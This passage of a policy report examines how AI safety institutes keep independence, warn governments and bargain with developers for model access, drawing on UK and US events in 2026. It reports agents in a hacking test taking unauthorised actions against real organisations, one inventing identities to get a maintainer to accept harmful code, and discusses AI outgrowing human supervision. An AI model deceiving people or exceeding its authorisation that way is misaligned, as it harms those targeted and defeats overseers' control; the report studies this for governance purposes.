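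Politicians may respond to legal independence by choosing friendlier heads. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments to West European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency had more formal independence. That makes sense, since a minister who cannot give orders to the head has more reason to care who the head is. Independence may still help, because an ally whom the minister cannot dismiss may deliver bad news. But a law on dismissal needs to come with a law on appointment, such as the one that gives a Commons committee a veto over who heads the Office for Budget Responsibility.

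Leadership turnover is a useful check on whether a body's legal independence holds in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors lost their jobs was a better indicator. By that standard, turnover at the US centre in 2026 is alarming, whatever Congress eventually writes into law.

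Custom can also protect a body that has little legal independence. The Dutch Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) is part of the economics ministry, yet since 1986 it has calculated the effects of political parties' election programmes, including those of the opposition. Politicians of all the main parties have found this useful, so a minister who interfered would annoy colleagues as well as opponents. An AI body founded in 2023 has not had time to establish such a custom, and its rivals for influence have much more money.

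Most of this research concerns regulators, whose decisions cost companies money. A body that only runs tests may face less pressure, or it may be easier to silence because no company is waiting for it to issue a licence. The studies support using a statute to make interference slower and more visible, but not relying on it to prevent interference.

### Matching the form to the task

The harder a body is meant to push for constraints on developers, the more legal protection it needs. A unit that tests in private and briefs ministers can work well inside a ministry, where it has security clearance and quick access to decisions. Once it publishes findings, it needs a legal right to do so even when ministers or developers object. If it is to recommend rules, it should have a legal duty to advise on them, as the Climate Change Committee has, so that its director is not blamed for volunteering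 a view.

Passing a statute takes time, and an act that lists dangers too precisely will be out of date within a year or two. A government that needs to move quickly can begin with a ministry unit and publish a charter containing the protections a statute would provide. Courts can't enforce a charter, but a minister who breaks it has to do so in public. The legislature can then turn the charter into law, preferably before the first serious dispute.

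The clauses below deal with the ways in which ministers have weakened bodies like these.

| Way of weakening the body | Clause that makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the head over policy or past employers | Fixed term of five years or more; dismissal only on listed grounds, with reasons given to the legislature |
| Leave the post empty | A deadline for appointment, and a deputy with full powers until then |
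| Halt or delay reports | Publication within a set number of weeks; a named official must justify any removal of secret details |
| Narrow the subject matter | A list of duties in the act, which ministers may extend but not shorten |
| Avoid asking for advice | Power to report on the body's own initiative |
| Ignore the advice | A written reply to the legislature by a fixed date |
| Freeze the money | A budget settled for several years, which the body may publicly call inadequate |

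A few signs suggest that the body's form has stopped working, whatever its documents promise. One is an acting head who has served for more than six months, especially if the same person also runs the parent agency. The body may report only on foreign models, or publish only when its reports support something the government has just announced. Senior staff may start to spend more time on the government's growth strategy than on tests. One annual check is to ask the director to name the last publication a minister would have preferred not to see. If the director cannot think of one, the legislature should ask to see what the body has left unpublished.

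## Advising and warning the government that funds the body

A safety body will eventually find something its government would rather not hear. Suppose a minister has told the legislature that developers are voluntarily screening laboratory requests and no law is needed. The body then checks five companies whose models give novices as much help as Model X, and finds that two do not screen these requests. The director can tell the minister in private, write a formal letter, give evidence to a legislative committee, or publish a report. If none of these works, someone on the staff may leak the result.

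### Who controls each route

A private briefing carries the least risk for the body. The minister can ask basic questions, challenge the numbers and change course before having to defend the old position in public. The director decides what to say, but the minister's office controls the minister's schedule, and senior officials may soften a written note on its way up. A minister can also ignore the advice without facing public criticism, because nobody outside government knows about it.

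Publishing private advice can give a government's critics evidence from its own experts, as happened in Britain during the pandemic. On 21 September 2020 SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown on a list of measures to consider introducing at once. Ministers chose milder ones. The minutes came out on 12 October, and the leader of the opposition called for a circuit-breaker the next day. A national lockdown began on 5 November, though publication may not have caused it, since infections were rising anyway.

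A formal letter records when the minister was told about a problem. In Britain, this matters because the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires them to correct any inadvertent error they make in Parliament as soon as they can. A minister who has read that two of five companies have no screen cannot in good faith repeat that screening is working. The body controls the letter's wording, but the minister usually decides whether anyone else sees it. Sending the letter loses the body some goodwill, since the minister may suspect the director of preparing to shift the blame.

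A letter to ministers causes less offence when a rule requires it. The governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, and people don't treat the letter as rebellion. A safety body could likewise have to write to ministers whenever a released model breaches a limit they have set. The Bank also replies in public when ministers write to it. In April 2026, two of its deputy governors published their reply to a government letter about AI in finance on the Bank's website (Breeden and Woods, 2026, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*).

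When a safety body gives evidence to a legislative committee, it presents its findings to people who can question the minister next. The committee chooses the questions, but in Britain ministers decide who appears and on what terms. The body's director risks saying something on camera that a minister then has to disown. However, the committee can include the findings in a report, which the British government by convention answers within two months.

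A published report reaches people who would never get a briefing. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for members of the upper house, quoted the UK institute's trends survey on AI models' growing ability to evade human control. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a member of the Lords quoting the institute's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", to a minister. But once a report is public, the body loses control over how people use its words, including its own government. When the survey came out in December 2025, Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed it as "evidence, not speculation" that would help Britain gain AI's benefits for growth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

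Only the person who makes an unauthorised disclosure controls it, and that person bears most of the consequences. Josie Stewart, a British Foreign Office official, gave BBC journalists information about the government's handling of the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. She lost her security clearance and then her job. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that her dismissal was unfair. British law protects some disclosures of wrongdoing or danger, but not those that break the Official Secrets Act, which has no public interest defence. American law protects federal staff who report a substantial danger to public safety, but not if they give classified material to the press.

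A leak from an AI safety body could also expose a developer's confidential information, and the developer might then withdraw access from everyone at the body. A leak can reveal a danger that officials are hiding, and the possibility of a leak may discourage them from doing so. But when staff think they need to leak, the body has usually lost its other ways of raising concerns.

### What staff are allowed to say

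In October 2009 Britain's home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had said in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. Johnson argued that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several other council members resigned. The government then issued principles to protect the academic freedom of independent advisers. Under these principles, ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected advice.

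Nutt was an outside scientist. Staff in a ministry unit have less freedom, and the limits vary with their employer and funding source.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Code | British civil servants, including the UK institute's | Letting personal politics affect the work; releasing official information without authority; obstructing a decision ministers have made | Blunt private advice; a complaint to the Civil Service Commission |
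| Guidance on evidence to select committees | British officials who appear as witnesses | Personal views on policy; revealing advice to ministers | Facts, test results and an explanation of the policy |
| 18 U.S.C. 1913 | Anyone spending money that Congress has appropriated | Spending it to influence legislators or officials on laws or policy | Answering members of Congress; asking for laws through official channels |
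| Clauses in yearly US budget acts | US federal agencies | Asking the public to lobby Congress; propaganda that hides its source | Reports, testimony and open explanation of policy |
| Cost rules for US federal grants | Universities, charities and others with grants | Charging lobbying to the grant | Technical evidence that a legislator has requested; lobbying with other money |

The Civil Service Code requires officials to be honest and objective as well as impartial, and it forbids them to "ignore inconvenient facts" when they give advice. A tester who leaves the two unscreened companies out of a briefing to please the minister therefore breaks the Code, although people often read impartiality as a demand for silence. Impartiality means serving the present government so that a future government of another party could trust the same official. An official can publish the result about the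 five companies with ministers' authority and remain impartial, but would not be impartial in telling a newspaper that the minister's policy has failed.

The guidance on select committees, known as the Osmotherly Rules, goes further. Officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. Ministers should normally agree when a committee asks for a particular official, but they make the final choice. Parliament has never approved these rules. A director who follows them can tell a committee that two companies have no screen, but must reply that it is a matter for ministers if asked whether the law should require one.

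The heads of British government departments have a formal way to disagree with ministers about spending, for which they answer personally to Parliament. If a head thinks a minister's spending plan is improper, unworkable or poor value, they can ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The head then carries out the instruction, and the department normally publishes it, so everyone can see that the official objected and that the minister took responsibility. No equivalent exists for safety advice, though a government could easily create one.

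The American statute dates from 1919. Congress widened it in 2002 to cover attempts to influence policy as well as legislation, and replaced criminal penalties with fines. The Justice Department has long read the statute as aimed at large campaigns that urge the public to press Congress, though its wording seems to stop an agency from saying anything useful.

The clauses in yearly budget acts cause agencies more trouble in practice, because Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, rules on breaches. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken them while promoting a rule on water pollution. The agency had written a message for supporters to share on social media, and readers could not tell that the agency had written it. Staff had also linked an official blog to campaign pages with a form for writing to Congress. A testing body should therefore also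 be careful about which pages it links to.

Neither the statute nor the budget clauses stop the US centre from telling Congress what its tests found, but an administrative rule requires agencies to clear testimony and proposed bills with the White House budget office. Individual employees have more protection on paper. A 1912 law preserves their right to give information to Congress, and a recurring budget clause bars the government from paying the salary of any official who stops them.

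Grant rules matter most in countries such as India and Canada, where much of the safety research takes place outside government. In 2016 the British government proposed a clause barring grant holders from using the money to influence Parliament or ministers. Scientists objected that the clause could stop researchers from telling officials about their results. The government paused it and later issued narrower standards, which bar grant holders from spending the grant on paid lobbying. A similar clause for an AI safety programme should state that sharing research findings and answering officials' questions do not count as lobbying.

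### The letter of 29 November 2026

The UK institute's best-known warning was a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AI Security Institute, 2026) on a Sunday. Burnham read parts of it aloud the next afternoon to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, and it was published online that day at his request. The government's website lists it as a publication of the Prime Minister's Office.

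The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which builds the next, without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They stressed their uncertainty, but thought that if nothing changed, AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to supervise it. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report, signs of such a process might appear only after it had begun.

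The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that AI, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that each OpenAI researcher oversaw AI agents doing almost six eight-hour days' worth of work per day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Neither figure means that the companies' models develop themselves, and Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

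The directors argued that partial automation is also dangerous. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and errors that those models miss can affect the next generation. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that watches only released products will therefore learn about new abilities late, as will most testing bodies, which were set up to examine models shortly before launch.

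The letter included caveats. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data, and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow the developments it described. Much of the data came from developers' own assessments, which is a real weakness in a letter written partly to warn about those developers. However, companies that want light regulation have little reason to exaggerate how fast human involvement is declining.

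The directors noted that developers set their own limits on acceptable danger and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to them. That is close to an argument for compulsory checks, but the letter announced only draft voluntary standards, due within weeks, on monitoring models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. The institute had stayed at the third of the five positions, recommending practices.

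### Whether the letter changed anything

Burnham responded quickly by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails". People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. According to 10 Downing Street, he also offered other countries the institute's expertise, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

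On this reading, the institute, a technical body, changed policy. Within a day of its four-page document, the head of government had repeated its argument and reorganised part of the Cabinet around it. His stress on human control also seems new. In September he had spoken of a single set of world principles and standards to secure transparency and access, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report of the speech.

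The dates better fit a different reading, that Burnham welcomed the letter because he already wanted to make its argument and needed an authority to quote. By 23 September he had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year. That month he told the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, he telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. A few days earlier, a cyberattack that he said AI tools had enabled had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

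His measures also left developers free to refuse. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The cyber security bill he promised to pass covers essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. The £500 million he cited was already in the Budget and also pays for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share is unclear. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

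Earlier warnings had much less visible effect. The institute reported in its December 2025 survey that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. Two months later Narayan gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He welcomed a shift in international discussion away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms people were already experiencing. Asked about approval before release, as medicines require, he made the institute part of the case against it, replying that Britain combined enforcement after release with the institute's testing beforehand and calling this "an appropriate starting position".

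In April, Narayan (2026) repeated in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and described the institute's role as building evidence for government. By October he was speaking of "the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

The evidence had changed in between. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the 2025 survey found early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen from eight months to less than five, and over the following months AI agents broke into real systems. Britain also got a new prime minister in July, so it isn't possible to say how much of the change came from the institute's findings.

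The institute may have had more influence through unrecorded conversations. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He credited Narayan with improving his colleagues' understanding of AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. A minister who can explain the findings to colleagues may help a testing body more than a well-written letter, but this influence depends on that minister staying in the job.

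### The committee that waited

The institute's dealings with Parliament had gone less smoothly that summer. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that the request "went unconfirmed until this week". The date the institute then proposed fell in a recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. He sent a copy to the AI minister.

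The institute had a partial excuse. The government abolished its parent ministry in July, and the disruption was serious enough for the House of Lords to hold an urgent question about it, according to Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Parliament also takes a long break in August. But another public body answered a committee in the same period. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is dated 25 June, and the reply from the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) is dated 16 July. Writing a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, but a body that cannot arrange a meeting can still write to explain why.

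An outsider can't tell from Byrne's letter whether the institute was slow or was waiting for a minister's permission, and the director takes the blame either way. On 30 November, when the prime minister wanted Parliament to hear from the institute, members had the institute's letter within a day of its date. Burnham's office published a follow-up that evening, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

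The committee got its hearing on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists de Zoete on the last panel, beside the head of the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business ministry. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, now at an organisation called Resolution, was on the first. Irving could give his own opinion on what the law should be, while de Zoete represented ministers.

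Those ministers had not made up their minds. Three weeks earlier Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Officials can say very little about a policy that is still undecided. Byrne nonetheless said after the session that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). He used the admission to launch a standing inquiry. A few days later *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

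A director can make a repeat of the summer's delay less likely by asking the minister for standing permission to brief committees on published findings, and by agreeing two dates a year with each relevant committee. The body should reply to every request within ten working days, even if only to name the minister who has yet to agree, so that the committee knows whom to chase.

### Dropping the word "safety"

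A body can also adapt to the government that funds it before it has any bad news to deliver. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, mainly with the Trump administration in mind, which had taken office in January. Three days before the renaming, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* described the change as mostly an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but still sensible.

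The institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. It replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" among the reasons its website gave for testing models. It also removed mentions of "unequal outcomes", harm to "individual welfare" and "public accountability", according to Politico's comparison of the old and new text, quoted by Transformer. Campaigners objected to the narrower remit.

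The AI Security Institute kept its work on weapons, hacking, crime and AI systems that escape human control. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it would continue to take that last risk seriously. The technology secretary, Kyle, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still lists "risks from autonomous systems" in its remit. Transformer argued that ministers had separated these subjects from a dispute about bias that would have weakened support for them in Washington.

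The new name is unlikely to be the main thing that protected the institute's budget, because the US centre also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and its funding stayed flat, at a small fraction of the institute's. The institute's leaders had direct access to the prime minister, and by November 2026 it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A record like this gives a finance ministry a reason to keep paying.

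The change also did not secure lasting goodwill in Washington. Nineteen months later the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers. The institute regained access after Narayan lobbied for it. Britain still has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing, although Kyle told The Times on the weekend before the renaming that he was confident Trump would not oppose one.

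The renaming seems to have narrowed the institute's range of subjects and reduced trust in it, but it also spared the institute a quarrel it would probably have lost. The dropped subjects remained as important as before. In February 2026 Narayan praised the Indian government's summit for its attention to immediate harms, such as violence against women, while the institute's remaining work was largely on the long-term dangers he thought had received too much attention. By November the prime minister wanted to hear about those long-term dangers. If the institute had given up its research on loss of control to suit the mood of early 2025, it could not have written its letter.

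Political priorities change faster than a team can build expertise. A body under pressure to adapt should therefore change its name and publicity first, then which results it emphasises. It should give up a whole line of testing only after finding another organisation to take over the staff, data and access to models. It should also publish a list of the work it has stopped, so that people do not assume someone is still doing it.

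### What to do with a finding that contradicts policy

It is best to agree a procedure before anyone needs it, because a minister will rarely accept a deadline for dealing with bad news that has already arrived. The timetable below uses the case of the two companies without a screen. The intervals are a judgement, based partly on the three weeks the cyber security centre took to answer a committee.

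| When | Whom to tell | What to give them | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A second team inside the body | The data and method, without the conclusion | Who checked it, and any disagreement |
| Day 3 | The minister, then the companies on the same day | A two-line notice to the minister; to each company, its own result | The companies' corrections, accepted or refused |
| Day 10 | The minister and the department's head, in one note | The result, its uncertainty, the policy statement it contradicts, and the options | Delivery time, and everyone who edited the note |
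| Day 20 | The minister, in person | A request for a decision | A minute that both offices have agreed |
| Day 25 | The minister, by formal letter, if there is no decision | The same facts and a date for reply | The letter and any answer |
| Day 35 | The chair of the responsible committee | Notice that a report is coming, and when | Anything held back, and the reason |
| Day 60 | The public | The report, with the government's reply beside it | Deleted passages and the official who deleted them |

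The body should tell the minister the result before it tells the companies, even if only by an hour. Otherwise a company's lobbyist may describe it to the minister first. The note on day 10 should quote the exact sentence that the finding contradicts, in this case the minister's statement that developers are screening voluntarily, so that the duty to correct the record is hard to overlook. The body should send the note to the minister and the head of the department together so that nobody can block it before it reaches them.

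If people could come to harm before day 60, the director phones the minister, the company and the responsible emergency or security service on day 0, and the timetable continues alongside the emergency response. If the evidence is secret, the committee step still applies, but the recipient must have clearance, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does.

A British ministry unit needs ministers' authority to take the steps on days 35 and 60, so the minister has to approve the whole timetable in advance. An American director needs clearance to testify, but can complain about suppression to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress.

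If the minister still refuses to release the report, the director should ask for a written refusal with reasons, as a department head does over spending, and for permission to show it to the committee chair. The director must then comply or resign. Resigning frees the director to argue about policy but not to disclose the unpublished result, because the duty to protect official information continues.

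A successor, an auditor or a public inquiry will have to work from this record, so it should show whether the body failed to notice the problem, noticed it and kept quiet, or gave a warning that the minister rejected. Staff should write each entry the same day and keep the testers' first draft of the note with the version the minister received.

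## Pressing developers while depending on them for access

Most findings about unreleased models exist only because a developer gave testers access, and that developer can refuse it next time. A director therefore has to press companies for better safeguards while asking them for access.

### What each side gets from voluntary access

Voluntary access usually rests on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of each side's intentions that courts do not normally enforce. The US centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. By May 2026 the parties had rewritten both, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, Narayan told Parliament.

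A generous agreement gives testers much more than a user account. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, including versions that customers never see, along with internal security information. The researchers also looked for ways round early safeguards, using data from Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. Their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

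Testers could not get most of this access by buying a subscription after launch. Only the developer can supply a version of Model X that does not refuse the novices' requests, and testers may need one of the developer's engineers to tell them whether a blank answer means the model lacks the information or the connection failed.

Public testing bodies give developers expertise that is hard to hire. Governments employ weapons specialists whose work is secret, so a public body can warn a company that an answer is dangerously accurate without revealing how it knows. Testers also find faults early enough to fix. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in February 2026, said that the UK institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. A company can then say in its launch documents that a government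 tested the product, which helps with cautious customers and with politicians considering compulsory tests.

Depending on a developer for access can soften a report even when nobody makes a threat. The person who arranges the testers' accounts is often on the developer's safety staff and had to argue inside the company for letting them in. A harsh report makes it harder for that ally to win the next argument, and the testers know it. They may drop a comparison with a rival's product, describe a failure as an area for further work, or publish six weeks after the launch. Each choice is defensible on its own, and outsiders never see what the testers cut.

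The British government has also given up an easy way to push back against developers. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. Discretion is reasonable before a launch, since naming a model under test would reveal a company's plans. After the launch, however, the same silence means that customers cannot tell which companies gave the testers access.

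### September and October 2026

On 4 August 2026 the UK institute published its report on the hacking test in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. The report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. Ticong counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. The institute itself had enabled internet access and disabled the developer's hacking safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed the problem on 28 July, a week before publication.

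Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without the UK institute having tested it. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute had been among the few bodies allowed to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch.

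Some evidence points to American policy as the reason for the refusal, although the timing might suggest retaliation. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic had also accepted that failures in its own security controls contributed to the July incident, which makes retaliation seem less likely. However, Mythos 5 had been limited to selected US organisations too, and the institute was still allowed to test it. Ticong leaves open why its successor was treated differently. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An unexplained refusal can make testers more cautious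 even if nobody meant it as a warning.

Without the institute's tests, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own figures to judge whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. In the company's simulations, severely harmful actions occurred in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but Anthropic cautioned that these results do not predict behaviour in the real world. The institute had caught the older model misbehaving and was the obvious body to test the new one.

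On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

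That motive is sensible if a model is good at breaking into computers, but the claim about "every" model needs a qualification. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. Both statements can be true if the Americans finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra first.

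The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The Business Times carried Reuters' account of the report in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. In a speech the next day, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

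Much of this story comes from unnamed officials, so it helps to separate what people said on the record.

| Event | On the record | From press reports or unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 released without UK testing | Anthropic said only US organisations had the model; the institute's director told MPs the same | British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift"; Anthropic gave no explanation |
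| US request to withhold models | Neither the White House nor the companies confirmed it | A US official described it to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Return of access | Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Washington reversed the request after Narayan lobbied |

The on-the-record evidence that access returned is thinner than the headlines suggested. The only model Narayan named belongs to Google, which the reported request did not cover, and he said only that he was "very confident" about testing the latest models in general. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is also the interval between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. By the time the Telegraph's story appeared, 40 days had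 passed since the release of Mythos 5.1.

A testing body can therefore lose its access through another government's decision, whatever it says about the companies. There were warning signs by summer. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. In July Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that Britain could find its access to technology cut off "at the whim of its partners", in the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. A British director can do little about a decision in Washington except ask each developer, before signing an agreement, which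 other governments can overrule it.

### When public pressure is worth the risk

A small model helps show when a body should go public about a developer and when it should keep pressing in private. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real body.

Public pressure is a better choice than private pressure alone when its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. The expected benefit is the added chance that the developer changes its practice, multiplied by the public's gain from that change. The expected harm is the added risk that the developer ends access because of the criticism, multiplied by the value of that access.

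Suppose a body depends on the maker of Model X for all its access, and that access is worth 100 units. Persuading the company to screen laboratory requests would be worth 60 units. Going public raises the chance of persuading the company by 20 percentage points and the risk of losing access by 15. The expected gain is 12 units and the expected loss is 15, so the body should keep talking in private. The table changes one assumption at a time.

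| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, voluntary access | 0.20 × 60 = 12 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | Private |
| Legal right to test the model, so that only extras worth 30 are at risk | 12 | 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 | Public |
| Access spread evenly over five developers | 12 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | Public |
| Joint position with other countries, which cuts the risk to 5% | 12 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Public |
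| A 30% chance that another government ends access anyway | 12 | 0.70 × 0.15 × 100 = 10.5 | Public |

A legal right, such as the EU AI Office's power to demand tests, removes most, but not all, of the danger. A company can obey the law and still stop answering the testers' questions, send an unhelpful lawyer to every meeting, and supply the model on the last permitted day. The 30 units represent the help that the law cannot compel.

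Having several cooperating developers protects a body only if they are unlikely to withdraw together. The reported request in September covered two of the most important companies. If two of the five left, the expected loss in the table would double to 6, which is still below the gain. The loss would be higher if those two made the most dangerous models, since access to a weaker company's models is a poor substitute.

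A joint position gives developers more to lose by refusing, because a developer that shuts out one country's testers also loses the others' help. But partners may insist on softer wording. If the compromise cuts the added chance of success from 20 percentage points to 8, the expected gain falls to 4.8 and the joint statement is no longer worth making. A joint position without the United States also wouldn't have helped much in September, when the US government was the one objecting.

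The last row matters most for Britain. If a body may lose access whatever it does, keeping quiet does less to protect that access. With these numbers, public pressure becomes the better choice once the risk of another government cutting off access exceeds 20%. Precarious access is a reason to be more careful about criticising developers only when the developers are the ones who might withdraw it.

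The model also doesn't account for how staff will tend to overestimate *V*, since early access makes their work interesting and their institute important. Nor does it account for what the body does with its access. Private fixes are worth a good deal, but a body that would never publish anything a developer disliked should count its access as worth less than 100, because the public gains nothing from knowledge the body keeps to itself.

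If a body softens its reports after a developer refuses access, developers have reason to refuse again. The body can avoid this bargaining by publishing every result on a schedule fixed in advance, so that no single report is open to negotiation and developers decide only whether to take part. But some may decline at the start, when the body has little to offer them.

### Regulatory capture and the movement of staff

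A developer has less need to withdraw access if the testers already share its views. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to win control of the rules made for them, because each company has a great deal at stake and each member of the public very little. His argument applies only loosely to a body that tests but awards no licences. The lawyer James Kwak describes a closer fit in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), arguing that regulators can adopt an industry's views without any bribe or promise, because they identify with its people, admire them and meet them socially.

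AI testers are unusually exposed to the risk of sympathizing with the developers they test. Many trained in the same departments as the developers' safety staff and worry about the same dangers. The UK institute's first chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. A tester who fears loss of control may be most lenient with the company that talks most about that danger.

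Studies of whether the prospect of a job in industry makes officials lenient have had mixed results. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared American patent examiners' decisions on applications from firms that later hired them with their decisions on other firms' applications. The examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and patent quality, measured by how often later work cited the patents, suffered.

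*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite among 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator, who handled 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of how hard the lawyers fought each case included the damages collected and whether they also pursued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the regulator had generally been tougher, apparently because winning cases showed employers what they could do. The paper found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

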